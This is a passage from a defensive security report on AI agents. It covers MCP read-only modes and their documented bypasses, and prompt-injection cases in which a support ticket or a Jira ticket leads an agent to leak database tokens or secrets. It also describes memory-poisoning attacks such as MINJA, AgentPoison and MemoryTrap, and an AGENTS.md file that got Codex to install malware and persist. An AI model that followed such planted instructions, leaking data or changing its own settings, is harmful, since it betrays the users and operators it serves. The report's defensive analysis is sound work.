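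6. **Prepare a rollback.** The company keeps earlier versions so that it can restore one within minutes. One employee on night duty can be allowed to do this alone, since two people have already approved the old text, but should not be able to write a new one. The release program gives the restored text a new version number and signature, and the assistant rejects any lower number. Otherwise, an intruder could bring back an outdated prompt whose signature was still valid. The company then has to find the conversations that used the bad version and decide whether to warn the people who relied on them.

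The process takes time and people. In a company with two developers, each may approve whatever the other writes, and a reviewer who sees many small changes may stop reading them carefully. The process also offers little protection against someone who controls the machine that runs the assistant, since that person can turn off the checks. An hour's delay before a change to Lilli's instructions would be a small drawback for McKinsey, which has tens of thousands of users. A shop could ask its manager and one other employee to approve changes and leave the signing to its software supplier.

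Approval also doesn't make a prompt good. If the head of a company wants a biased instruction, two employees will probably approve it, and the signature will be valid. The instructions that xAI published in May included one telling Grok not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". The Decoder thought similar instructions in the altered prompt might explain why Grok had cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, though xAI had not confirmed a connection.

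Write controls cannot catch a bad instruction that the company has approved, but other people can object to it if they can read the prompt. McKinsey could show Lilli's prompts to its consultants without publishing them, and the consultants know the work well enough to notice a slanted instruction about how to value a company. McKinsey would first have to remove any passwords or client names. Readers would also learn what the assistant refuses to do, which could help someone trying to get around those rules.

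## Read-only modes for the tools that agents use

A company can keep its system prompts in one store that the assistant reads and only a release program can change. An agent that handles orders, tickets and files is harder to confine because it reaches many stores through many tools, any of which may be able to change data. Developers therefore often offer a read-only mode, which should let the agent look things up without changing them. How well the mode works depends on which part of the system blocks writes.

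### How an agent calls a tool

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, for example one that searches a database or one that sends email. The application in which the user works with the model contains an MCP client, which connects to the server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification dated 28 July 2026, describes the exchange:

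1. The client asks the server for its list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description and the inputs the tool expects.
2. The model chooses a tool based on the conversation and fills in the inputs.
3. The client sends the call to the server, which does the work.
4. The client gives the result to the model.

A tool's result may contain text that a stranger wrote, such as a customer's message in a database, so returning it to the model can deliver a prompt injection. Under the specification, a person "SHOULD" always be able to refuse a call, which in such standards is a strong recommendation. A requirement would use "MUST".

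Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional but recommends OAuth for servers that clients reach over the web. OAuth is a common standard under which a client receives a token that carries specific rights, called scopes. In the specification's examples, "files:read" and "files:write" are separate scopes. If a client with only "files:read" tries to write, the server should refuse and name the missing scope. Because the server checks the token, the restriction doesn't depend on the model's behavior.

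But the specification also advises a client acting for a user to respond by requesting a token with the additional scope. An agent that has followed a planted instruction could therefore trigger a request for write access on the user's screen. If the user approves it out of habit, the agent gains write access.

An MCP server that runs on the user's own computer usually takes its credentials from its environment, for example a database password stored in the computer's settings. MCP adds no scopes in this case, so the server can do whatever those credentials allow.

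### May a client rely on the read-only label?

An MCP tool can have annotations, which are short statements about how it behaves. One of them, readOnlyHint, indicates whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged. A client might let the model call a tool marked read-only without asking the user first. If the annotation is missing, the client should assume the tool can write.

The specification states that "clients MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". Even a trusted server's annotations are only hints, and Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, warns that they may not describe a tool faithfully.

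This leaves each client to decide which servers to trust. In a March blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026) reports that most clients treat a server as trusted once it is installed. A client may therefore rely on the label of a hastily downloaded server as much as the label of one that the company's own staff wrote.

Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag that it could not trust. The blog post concedes that a server can claim to be read-only and delete files anyway, and it recommends network controls or sandboxing (running a program in a closed-off environment) where someone needs a guarantee. The label is still useful because it spares users unnecessary confirmations when a server is honest. A client can also act more safely on an unknown server's label if it marks a tool as destructive rather than harmless, because an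 unnecessary warning does little harm, while wrongly trusting a tool could do a lot.

### Six places to enforce read-only access

The places where a system can enforce read-only access differ widely in strength. This table runs from weakest to strongest, judged only by how well each protects the original data from change:

| Place | What defeats it |
|---|---|
| An instruction to the model | Planted text that the model follows instead |
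| The tool's own label | A server that lies or has a bug, or a client that ignores the label |
| A filter on the text of a query | A form of query that the filter's author did not foresee |
| A read-only database transaction | A query that ends the transaction, or a command with effects outside the database |
| A database account without write rights | A right that the administrator forgot to remove, or another tool that uses a different account |
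| A separate copy of the data | Credentials for the original that the agent can also reach |

The middle of the order is not strict, since a careful filter can protect better than a read-only transaction that any query can end. But the account has a clear advantage over the places above it because the database checks the account's rights on every command, regardless of how the command arrived or was worded.

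Filters fail because SQL offers many ways to do the same thing. One MCP server checked that each query started with SELECT, the word for retrieving data. According to OSV's entry on this 2025 flaw, the software beneath the filter accepted several commands in one query, so a harmful command could follow a harmless one.

Banning dangerous commands by name works only if the list is complete. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, used such a list in its PostgreSQL server, but HOL's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) reports that the list left out a function that changes database settings.

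A more serious gap in the same server involved a command that exports table data to another program on the database machine. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), an attacker could run operating-system commands on a customer-managed database machine by placing this command in content that the agent would process. The attacker needed no login, because a logged-in user's agent would send the command. Rapid7 notes that the attack worked in the server's default read-only mode. A read-only transaction would not have prevented it either, because PostgreSQL treats exporting a table as a read.

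AWS fixed both flaws in version 1.1.7 on 25 June 2026, about eleven weeks before it published its bulletin on the second one. Its strongest recommended control, described in a related bulletin (AWS, 2026), is to connect the server through a database account that has only the rights the server needs. This control does not depend on the filter. AWS warns against using an administrator's account, which bypasses row-level security and can read stored credentials.

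Other reports from 2026 suggest that these were not isolated mistakes. Draxlr's *MCP Servers for SQL*, a vendor's guide, says that the independent researcher Maximilian Hildebrand found ways around the read-only modes of 14 MCP servers for SQL databases. It does not say how many servers he tested, so we can't calculate a failure rate. PointGuard AI's *Three Database MCP Servers Break in Three Different Ways (CVE-2025-66335)* says that the security company Akamai reported in May that Apache Doris's server had a faulty query check. Akamai also found that one of Alibaba's servers exposed data to callers who had not logged in, which Alibaba declined to fix.

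A filter that blocks every change can still expose data the agent shouldn't see. Forkast, a news site, describes a flaw in a server called Postgres MCP Pro that involved database functions for reading files on the server's disk. An agent that should have seen only the tables could have read other files too. Forkast recommends using an account that lacks the right to read those files, so the account's read rights need as much care as its write rights.

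### PostgreSQL: a query that ended its own restriction

A transaction is a group of database commands that succeed or fail together. PostgreSQL can mark one as read-only, and it then refuses to change any stored tables until the transaction ends. Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL relied on this feature. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025), from the research team of a monitoring company, shows how the server handled a query:

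1. It took an open connection to the database from a shared pool.
2. It started a read-only transaction.
3. It ran the query that the agent had sent.
4. It cancelled the transaction and returned the connection to the pool.

If the agent sent a command to delete every table, the database refused it at the third step, as the server's developers had intended. But the server also accepted several commands in one query, so an agent could send SQL's ordinary command for ending a transaction, followed by the deletion. The database would then carry out the deletion, and the server could not cancel it at the fourth step because the transaction had already ended.

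In Datadog's example, a user tells a chatbot that the customer database needs to be prepared for a migration and asks it to run such a query unchanged. The query deletes all the tables. PostgreSQL enforced the read-only rule correctly, but the server had applied the rule in a way that let the agent switch it off. Biba had pointed out a similar problem with file permissions in Multics.

An account without write rights would have prevented the deletion, because ending a transaction does not change what an account may do. Datadog recommends such an account but found that it left a smaller problem, since an attacker could still change the settings of a connection that other users' queries might share. If the attacker set the time limit for queries to one millisecond, other users' slower queries would fail.

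By default, the server discarded a connection after ten seconds without use, and the altered setting was lost with it. A quiet service would therefore recover almost immediately, but a busy one might never leave the connection unused for that long, so the attack would last longest where it affected the most people. The attacker would not have changed any stored data.

Datadog's patch used a form of query that allows only one command and discarded the connection after each call. Getting it to users proved slower than writing it:

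| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | The first version of the server comes out with the flaw |
| 27 November 2024 | Another researcher reports the flaw |
| 1 April 2025 | Datadog, unaware of the earlier report, reports it with a patch |
| 9 April 2025 | Zed Industries, which maintains its own version, receives the patch and releases it |
| 29 May 2025 | Anthropic fixes the source code and archives the server |

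Anthropic's fix did not reach the package that people installed. In August 2025, Datadog counted about 21,000 downloads a week of the flawed package, so people were still using the server after it was archived. The count does not measure how many databases were at risk, since one team may download a package many times and automated systems often do.

A client would have had good reason to trust this server because it came from the company that introduced MCP. The server could still write data, even though its developers were honest about what they meant it to do.

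### Supabase: a support ticket that asked for secrets

Supabase, which hosted Moltbook's database, also has an MCP server. In 2025 the AI security company General Analysis demonstrated an attack that used the server's normal functions. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) quotes the central part of General Analysis's account.

A developer uses Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, and asks the agent to list the latest support tickets. The agent reaches the database through an account called service_role, which bypasses row-level security. One of the tickets contains instructions addressed to the agent. They tell it to read a private table called integration_tokens and add the contents to the ticket as a new message. Such tokens typically give access to other services. The attack has five steps:

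| Step | Kind | Would a read-only account for the agent stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker submits a ticket with the instructions | Write | No, the support form uses other rights |
| The agent reads the ticket | Read | No |
| The agent reads the private table | Read | No, unless the account also lacks the right to read that table |
| The agent adds the table's contents to the ticket | Write | Yes |
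| The attacker opens the ticket | Read | No, but the secrets are not there |

The agent was a confused deputy because it could read the private table and the attacker could not. Its one write added a message to a ticket. This is routine in a support system and damaged no existing data, but the message put secrets where the attacker could see them. Bell's rule against copying secrets into a public file was meant to prevent this.

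Willison acknowledged that Supabase's documentation already recommended read-only mode, and agreed that the mode would have blocked this route. But he considered the risk enormous even in that mode, and asked the company to describe that risk more openly.

The developer could also have given the agent an account that could not read integration_tokens, since listing tickets does not require it, or one subject to row-level security, with policies that hid the private rows. Either change would have stopped the attack before the model received the secrets, one step earlier than a read-only account would have.

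### How Supabase responded

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025) says that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP. Its author admits that his first reaction was to dispute the setup in the demonstration. He then accepted that many people now build software with AI directly on live databases, without a separate test system or a security team.

The post also denies that MCP bypasses row-level security. This is true for accounts subject to those rules, but the post acknowledges that the server in the demonstration ran with higher rights, so the rules gave no protection.

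Supabase wrapped query results in warnings that told the model not to follow commands in the results, and tested the warnings on weaker models, which prompt injections fool more easily. It also experimented with models that look for dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it, and Supabase's post lists them under "Where We Got It Wrong".

The read-only mode is stronger because it runs the agent's queries as a PostgreSQL user without write rights. It also disables the server's other tools that make changes, such as those that pause a project or merge two versions of a database. Those tools do not use the query account, so restricting that account alone would leave them available. Users can also limit the server to one project or switch off whole groups of tools.

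Supabase's main recommendation is never to connect an agent directly to production data, meaning the live data that customers depend on. It suggests using test databases or copies with disguised personal details instead. If an agent deletes every table in a copy, the developer can make another. But an exact copy of the customer table is as useful to a thief as the original, so protecting against leaks depends on disguising the personal details. A copy also goes out of date, so it won't work for an agent that has to tell a customer where today's delivery is.

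Supabase recommends that people who keep using live data manually approve every tool call. It warns that users will tire of approving calls and that part of a call may be off-screen. In the demonstration, a developer who read the agent's second query would have had a good chance of noticing that the agent was now requesting tokens instead of tickets. After fifty harmless queries that morning, the same developer might have approved it without reading it.

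### Leaks that need no write

An agent in read-only mode can still read a planted instruction and follow it. Supabase calls prompt injection its "number one concern" even in this mode. An attacker can still steal data if the agent has a way to send it out that doesn't depend on the blocked writes.

The simplest way for a read-only agent to leak data is through its answers. Suppose the appliance shop's assistant uses a read-only account that can see every customer's order. A stranger who persuades it to look up someone else's delivery address gets the address in the reply, without planting a document or changing a record.

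An attacker outside the conversation can steal data through a web request. *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets* (Willison, 2025) describes an attack on Cursor by the security company Zenity Labs. Some companies automatically turn support emails into tickets in Jira, a program for tracking work. Zenity's ticket blamed an error on a "rotten apple" in the company's code, which it described as a long string with a certain beginning, and asked Cursor to find the string and check it on a website. The string was a secret, and Cursor would send it to the attacker's site as part of the web address, without writing to any database.

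A tool that fetches web pages could accurately be labeled read-only, since fetching a page normally changes nothing on the server. A client that skips confirmation for read-only tools would then allow the fetch without asking the user. MCP has a separate annotation, openWorldHint, for tools that interact with outside parties, so a client needs to check both annotations.

Willison calls the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The Supabase server provided all three, and its write function was the outside channel. Read-only mode removes that channel from the server, but other tools in the session may still provide one. A Model Context Protocol post points out that users routinely combine tools from several servers, so nobody can judge the risk of an email search tool without knowing what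 else the agent can use. The post cites a demonstration in which a malicious calendar entry reached an agent that could also run code on the user's computer.

A client could track this during a session. After the agent has read untrusted content, the client would either block tools that can send data out or ask the user to approve their use. Biba's low-water-mark policy similarly lowers a program's rights. The client would need to know which tools handle private data and which can send it out, and MCP's current annotations indicate this only roughly. In March 2026, five proposals for additional or related annotations were open, including one by GitHub and OpenAI, but none had been adopted.

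The same post reports that about 17% of users turn on the read-only mode for GitHub's tools. Many of the others presumably want an agent that can edit code or open tickets, so leaving the mode off is not necessarily careless. Still, most users need another safeguard against unwanted writes.

An agent with read-only access can also cause harm without leaking anything. A customer could falsely claim in a ticket that the shop's manager had promised a full refund. The agent might repeat this as fact in its summary, and an employee who trusts the summary would then issue the refund with his own login.

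## MINJA: asking a question can also write to memory

An agent that can't change any company database may still keep its own memory. If it adds to this memory after each task, anyone who can give it a task can influence what the memory contains. When many people share the memory, a question from one of them can change the answers the others get.

### How past tasks become examples

Many agents save a record of each task, consisting of the user's query and the reasoning the agent used to answer it. When a new query arrives, the software finds the k saved records whose queries resemble it most and gives them to the model as examples. The model receives a prompt of this form:

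(q₁, R₁), (q₂, R₂), …, (qₖ, Rₖ), q

Here q is the new query, each qᵢ is an old query, and Rᵢ is the reasoning that went with it. The model tends to follow the pattern of these examples. If a hospital's agent has already worked out which tables show how long a patient stayed in intensive care, it can reuse that reasoning from the old record next time.

A shared memory collects useful examples faster, because a nurse's query can benefit from one that a doctor asked last week. But sharing also makes asking a question a write path. Lilli's search endpoint was a write path too, but McKinsey didn't intend the search log to shape later answers, which is the purpose of an agent's memory.

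### How MINJA plants a record

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, presented an attack called MINJA at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The attacker is an ordinary user who can't open the memory, edit a record or touch anyone else's queries. In the medical version, the attacker chooses two patients and tries to make the agent look up the second whenever somebody asks about the first. A doctor could then see the wrong prescription. The attack has four stages:

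1. The attacker asks a normal question about the first patient and adds a false explanation of why the agent should consult the second patient's data.
2. The agent repeats this explanation at the start of its own reasoning, where it links the two patients. The paper calls such a link a bridging step. The agent answers from the wrong data and saves the query with its reasoning.
3. The attacker asks again with part of the explanation removed. The agent retrieves the earlier record as an example and supplies the missing part itself.
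4. The attacker keeps shortening the explanation until none is left. The last record pairs an ordinary question with reasoning about the wrong patient.

Shortening the query makes the record easier to retrieve, because the software compares new queries with stored ones and a doctor's question won't contain the strange explanation. It also makes the record harder to spot, at least for someone who reads only the queries. As in PoisonedRAG, the planted text must be retrieved and then change the model's output, but here the agent itself writes the part that changes the output.

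### What the tests measured

Dong and colleagues tested the attack on three agents. EHRAgent answers questions from hospital records, and they tried to swap patients in the MIMIC-III database and medicines in the eICU database. RAP shops in a simulated online store, where they tried to swap products. The third agent answers multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU dataset, and they tried to move its answer four letters along whenever a certain term appeared.

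The MINJA paper reports two rates. The first, the planting rate, is the share of the attacker's queries for which the agent produced the reasoning the attacker wanted. The second is the share of later queries about the victim patient, medicine, product or term that the agent answered with this reasoning.

| Agent and data | Model | Records planted | Later answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, patients | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
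| EHRAgent, medicines | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP, products | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, products | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Exam questions | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Exam questions | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

Each row is an average over nine pairs. Across the whole table, the attack planted 98.2% of its records and changed 76.8% of later answers. The second figure is lower because a planted record changes an answer only if it appears among the examples for a differently worded question and the model follows it.

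The agents' average performance on other queries fell by less than 2% in the hospital and shopping tests, and by 10% on the exam questions. An operator who checked the hospital agent with questions about other patients would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

### AgentPoison needed a way into the store

Earlier researchers mostly studied what a malicious record should contain and assumed that the attacker could put it in the memory. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assumed that the attacker could insert a few records directly, for example because the agent used an outside retrieval service or copied pages from Wikipedia.

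Their attack also needs a trigger phrase, which appears in the planted records and later in a user's query. The researchers searched for a phrase that moves any query containing it to a region of the embedding space far from ordinary queries, where the planted records are the nearest ones. Queries without the phrase retrieve normal records, so the agent behaves as usual. In one scenario, the trigger makes a driving agent brake suddenly.

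The paper's abstract gives an average success rate above 80% with less than 0.1% of the records poisoned. Its introduction reports that queries with the trigger retrieved a planted record 82% of the time and that the whole attack succeeded 63% of the time. The 63% figure is the one to compare with MINJA's 76.8%, though the two attacks used different tasks and models.

Access control therefore helps more against AgentPoison than against MINJA. If only a trusted program can insert records, an AgentPoison attacker has to compromise that program or one of its sources. The same rule does little against MINJA, because the trusted program inserting the records is the agent itself.

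An attacker may not need an account. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the agent comes across a manipulated web page during normal work and saves something from it. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that one earlier attack through corrupted tool inputs required the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which a memory that removes duplicates would prevent.

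### Were MINJA's conditions too easy?

An attack's success rate in the laboratory depends on what else is in the memory. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026), Sunil, Sinha and colleagues argued that MINJA's test conditions were idealized, because a hospital system in daily use would already hold many correct records.

They tested this on health-record agents with one pair of patients and one question, about the length of a patient's last stay in intensive care. They wrote 50 versions of the false explanation and ran the attack with each. In the first test, the memory was empty, the attacker sent two queries, and the agent retrieved three records. They then added six legitimate records, two of them about the victim patient. In further tests, they doubled the attack queries to four, which made little difference, and had the agent retrieve more records.

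| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved | Answers changed, GPT-4o-mini | Answers changed, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six legitimate records | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six legitimate records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six legitimate records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six correct records almost stopped the attack. With Llama, the agent still accepted nearly all the bad records but followed the correct examples when it answered.

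The last row probably overstates the danger of retrieving more records. Six legitimate records and four attack queries make ten, so an agent that retrieves ten may be reading its whole memory. In a store with thousands of records, ten would be a small fraction.

Sunil and colleagues also tested a weaker attack than the original. Dong and colleagues used 15 attack queries for each pair of patients and shortened each one four times. If the agent saved every version, the attacker contributed about 75 records, against 54 from ordinary use. In Sunil and colleagues' test, the attacker contributed two records, against six from ordinary use. They also measured resemblance by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, while the original attack on EHRAgent used embeddings. A query that still carries part of a false explanation is longer than a plain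 question, which increases the edit distance between them.

MINJA's tests partly support the objection. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100, the share of changed answers in the patient test fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. For medicines it fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and for products it barely changed. But none of those queries concerned the victim patient, medicine or product. Sunil and colleagues included two that did, and records of such queries compete most strongly with a planted one.

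Sunil and colleagues expect real hospital systems, with millions of records, to be very hard to attack, which holds for a patient whom many staff have asked about. A newly admitted patient has no earlier records, so the attacker's records may be the closest match however large the memory is. The published rates are therefore a poor guide to the average risk in a busy system, but they may be reasonable for subjects that few people have asked about.

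### Defences that stored nothing or trusted too much

Sunil and colleagues also tried to block the bad records. Their software looked for suspicious phrases in queries and dangerous commands in the agent's code. It then gave each candidate record a trust score between 0 and 1, saved only records with high scores, and lowered those scores as the records aged.

They ran 101 attack queries against this defence. With GPT-4o-mini, 23 candidate records reached the scoring step and the software rejected all of them. This kept out the attacker's records but left the memory empty and therefore useless. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the software accepted 82 of 151 candidates and gave each a perfect score. Of these, 54 were the attacker's, and a filter that removes low-scoring records at retrieval would have kept them all.

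The same model served as both the agent and its guard, so a false explanation that worked on one may well have worked on the other. The scoring also compared answers with the known correct answers in the test data, which a hospital would not have for new questions from its staff.

Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o inspect queries instead. When they told it exactly what kind of substitution to look for, it caught 131 of 135 attack queries about patients but none of the 135 in the shopping test. When they gave it a general instruction to flag anything risky, it caught 53 of the shopping queries. But it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries about patients, and hospital staff would soon switch off such a filter.

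### Attacks that wait

A test run right after the attack can miss a record that the agent has not yet retrieved. Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks against agents with memory. The colleague describes the work in an article on the technology site Stuff.

The study covered four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. In slow-drift and backdoor attacks, an agent could look normal at every step until the effect appeared in a later interaction. An agent's behaviour could also look worrying at one stage and better at the next before the attack worked.

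The article gives no success rates and doesn't say how long the delays lasted, so it supports the claim that delays occur but doesn't show how common they are. Because of these delays, a clean result on the day of a suspicious query is weak evidence that the query did no harm. The researchers recommend following an agent through a whole series of interactions. This takes more work than a single check, and the tester still has to guess which later question would bring up the bad record.

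The delay also increases the number of days an alteration goes undetected, which is one of the factors in the estimate of its reach. A record about a rarely discussed patient may change only one answer in three months, and nobody will connect that answer with a query made months earlier.

### MemoryTrap: a package that rewrote Claude Code's notes

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, keeps notes about a user's preferences and projects in files on the user's computer. The version that Cisco examined copied the first 200 lines of these files into the system prompt, so changing those lines also changed the system prompt.

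Cisco's researchers prepared a software project that needed a package from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. npm packages can run code during installation. In the demonstration, the user asked Claude Code to set up the project, the agent offered to install what was missing, and the user approved. The package's code then overwrote the memory files of every project on the computer. It also changed a global setting so that a command ran before each prompt and added text to what the model received. If the user had turned the memory feature off, the code made another change that turned it back on at the next start.

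In the first test, the altered agent followed a harmless instruction to begin every answer with a set phrase. In the second, the researchers asked it where to store a secret API key, and it recommended putting the key directly in the source code and gave no warning.

Cisco reported the problem to Anthropic, and Claude Code 2.1.50 stopped placing user memories in the system prompt. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, by a Cisco researcher who worked on the finding, names the problem MemoryTrap and calls the change "the right fix for the path we found". The fix gives the memories less authority over the model, but it doesn't stop a program on the user's computer from editing them. Cisco reports no change to the setting that runs a command before each prompt.

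Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the user of the machine, including scripts that run as that user, and that users have to vet the packages they install. This position is defensible because code running with a programmer's rights can already steal passwords or alter the source code directly, and an assistant can't prevent that by protecting its memory files. But changes to those files can remain after the programmer deletes the package. The programmer may not think to check them, and the agent may go on giving bad advice that looks like its own.

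### Links that ask an assistant to remember a company

The case with the most evidence of real use came from marketing. On 10 February 2026, Microsoft (2026) described "Summarize with AI" buttons on companies' web pages. Clicking the button opened the visitor's AI assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and either remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future conversations.

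Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind among links in email traffic. They came from 31 companies in fields including finance, health and legal services, and one sold security products. Free tools that generate such buttons are advertised as a way to get a brand into an assistant's memory.

Microsoft calls the technique "already widespread", but it counted only attempts. It doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether anyone received a biased recommendation. Its story about a finance chief who commits millions after clicking such a button is invented. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. It also sells an assistant and the security software it suggests for finding these links.

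The 31 companies presumably thought of this as search optimization, but a visitor who later asks the assistant for a neutral comparison of accountants would have reason to disagree.

### Have attackers used it?

Microsoft says every case it found involved real businesses, "not hackers or scammers". In November 2026, IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* reported that memory poisoning was "not being broadly used by attackers just yet". It cited David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, who said most demonstrations still came from researchers.

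The two statements are compatible because Microsoft was counting advertisers and Kasabji was talking about criminals. His judgement is an informed opinion that isn't based on a count. He also notes that a poisoned memory may leave no malware, stolen password or compromised account for security tools to find. A lack of known cases is therefore less reassuring than usual.

Attackers have already used a closely related route. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a file the company Forever Security found on a customer's computer. The file, named AGENTS.md, imitated the instructions programmers leave for coding agents and contained a command for OpenAI's agent Codex to install a malicious package. Forever says its software blocked the attempt. In Forever's own tests, Codex ran the malware more than 90% of the time.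 Codex also changed settings so that every later session ran the attacker's command.

This real attack aimed at a lasting change, and it is the only one of these cases that came from a criminal. But it changed an agent's settings through an instruction file, whereas MINJA works through memories the agent saves from its tasks. There is no report of anyone using MINJA outside research.

### Why a login does not settle the matter

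In all these cases, the agent or program that changes the memory is authorized to do so. MINJA's attacker logs in under his own name and asks questions, and the agent saves its work, both of which the system allows. The "Summarize with AI" link opens in the victim's browser, so the request to remember a company arrives under the victim's login. Cisco's package ran with the permissions of the programmer who had approved it. The agent is a confused deputy, so checking identity does not reveal the attack.

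Logins still help in a system with a shared memory. If the software saves the account name with each record, the operator can find everything a malicious user contributed. The operator can also limit how many queries each account may send, which matters because MINJA depends on repetition. Dong and colleagues reply that several attackers could divide the queries among themselves. That is easy on a public shopping site where anyone can open ten accounts, but harder in a hospital that gives each employee one.

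These systems don't decide separately whether a user may save to memory, so anyone who may ask a question can also add an example that other people's agents will follow. Lin and colleagues list write authorization first among the requirements for a secure memory, meaning that the system should decide whether a particular requester may put particular content in a particular store.

### Three ways to restrict saving

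An operator could give each user a separate memory, ask for confirmation before saving, or turn off automatic saving. Each works against some of the attacks:

| Restriction | MINJA | A link that says "remember" | A program that edits the files | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate memory for each user | Reaches only the attacker's own memory | Still works | Still works | Users lose each other's examples |
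| Confirmation by the user | The attacker confirms | The user can refuse | Asks nobody | Interruptions |
| No automatic saving | Stops it | May still work | Still works | The agent learns less |

Separate memories are the strongest defense against MINJA, but the software has to enforce the separation both when it saves records and when it retrieves them. Otherwise, a bad memory can pass to another user's chat or to a background helper agent, Cisco's Idan Habler warns in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*.

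An attacker could still take over the victim's account, as Dong and colleagues object, but this would require a stolen login, and ordinary authentication makes that difficult. They also argue that shared memory is common, citing ChatGPT's setting "Improve the model for everyone". As its name suggests, that setting is for improving the model, which is different from keeping a store that other users' agents search for examples.

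How much an agent loses when each user has a private memory depends on its work. A personal assistant loses almost nothing, since one customer's address is no use to another. A hospital agent loses the examples that made sharing attractive, and each new employee starts with an empty memory. The health-record study suggests that correct records crowd out bad ones, so a small private memory may also be easier to poison once a bad record gets in, for instance through a web page.

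**Confirmation before saving** is a good defense against the marketing links. A visitor who wanted a summary would have a good chance of noticing a request to save some company as a trusted source. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that the security company Forcepoint proposes holding back only certain memories, to limit the number of questions. If a new memory contradicted an old one about, say, a company's official travel agent, the software would wait for the user to decide. The user should see the exact words that the agent will save, because in tests cited by Lin and colleagues, saved notes sometimes expressed a claim more confidently than the user had.

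Confirmation by the person who asked is useless against MINJA, because the attacker is the one asking. The shopping agent in the tests already had such a check, since it saved a task only if the user judged that it had been carried out correctly. The attack still changed up to 98.9% of later answers. A shared memory needs approval from somebody else, as in Clark and Wilson's separation of duty. That person has to read the queue of proposed entries, and at a hospital would need to know enough about the records to notice a wrong patient number in plausible reasoning.

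**No automatic saving** means the agent saves only what a user explicitly asks it to. MINJA's queries would then add nothing to the shared memory, provided that users can't add to it by request. Marketing links might still work, because their text explicitly asks the assistant to save something. An assistant could refuse to save anything from a prompt that a link filled in, but it would have to record which words the user typed.

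It is less clear how much usefulness an agent loses this way. *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) tested 11 language models, varying how readily an agent's memory admitted new records. The effect on usefulness and risk was nonlinear, so an operator can't assume that saving half as much will halve both. At the retrieval stage, usefulness and risk changed together.

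Operators can combine the restrictions. A hospital might give every employee a private memory for preferences and maintain one shared set of examples that only two or three specialists can extend. The agent would read from both but save only to the private one. New employees would have good examples from their first day, and the agent could retrieve correct records instead of bad ones. The specialists would have to update the examples whenever the hospital changed its database, and until they did, the agent would repeat the outdated steps for everyone.

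## Recording the origin of each memory and limiting what it can authorize

A hospital can ask two or three specialists to approve every shared example, but most agents save notes too often for anyone to review them all. Another option is to let the agent save notes freely while the system records each note's origin and uses it to limit what the note can later authorize. The agent could then mention an account number it had found in an email but could not send money to that account.

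The limit on what a memory can authorize depends on its origin because its wording cannot show whether a request is legitimate. One of Siu and colleagues found a plausible legitimate reason for each of the 45 planted tasks in two collections of agent attacks. For example, changing the recipient of a recurring payment is theft in the test, but a tenant might ask for the same change when the landlord switches banks.

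### How labels combine

An information-flow label is a mark that records how far a system trusts a piece of data and stays with the data when a program copies or combines it. The software stores the label separately from the text. When it makes a new item out of old ones, the new item gets the lowest label among its sources:

label(new item) = min(label(source 1), …, label(source n))

This applies Biba's low-water-mark idea to data instead of programs. Suppose the appliance shop's agent has two notes about a supplier called Nordwerk and writes a third that summarizes them:

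| Item | Text | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "We pay Nordwerk on the first of the month." | The manager | Trusted |
| 2 | "Nordwerk's account number is now 4417." | An email from outside | Untrusted |
| 3 | "Pay Nordwerk on the first, to account 4417." | The agent's summary of items 1 and 2 | Untrusted |

Item 3 reads like the shop's own instruction, and only its label shows that a stranger supplied the number. But the rule is too strict here, because it makes the payment date, which came from the manager, as untrusted as the account number. Separate labels for the date and the number would fix this, but the software would then have to track each value as the model rewrites the text.

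A record of each memory's source also helps operators remove harmful content. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent kept deriving new skills from old ones. Removing only the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, while also removing everything derived from them recovered more, though not all of it. An operator can find those derived items only if the system has recorded what each one was derived from.

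### Origin-bound authority

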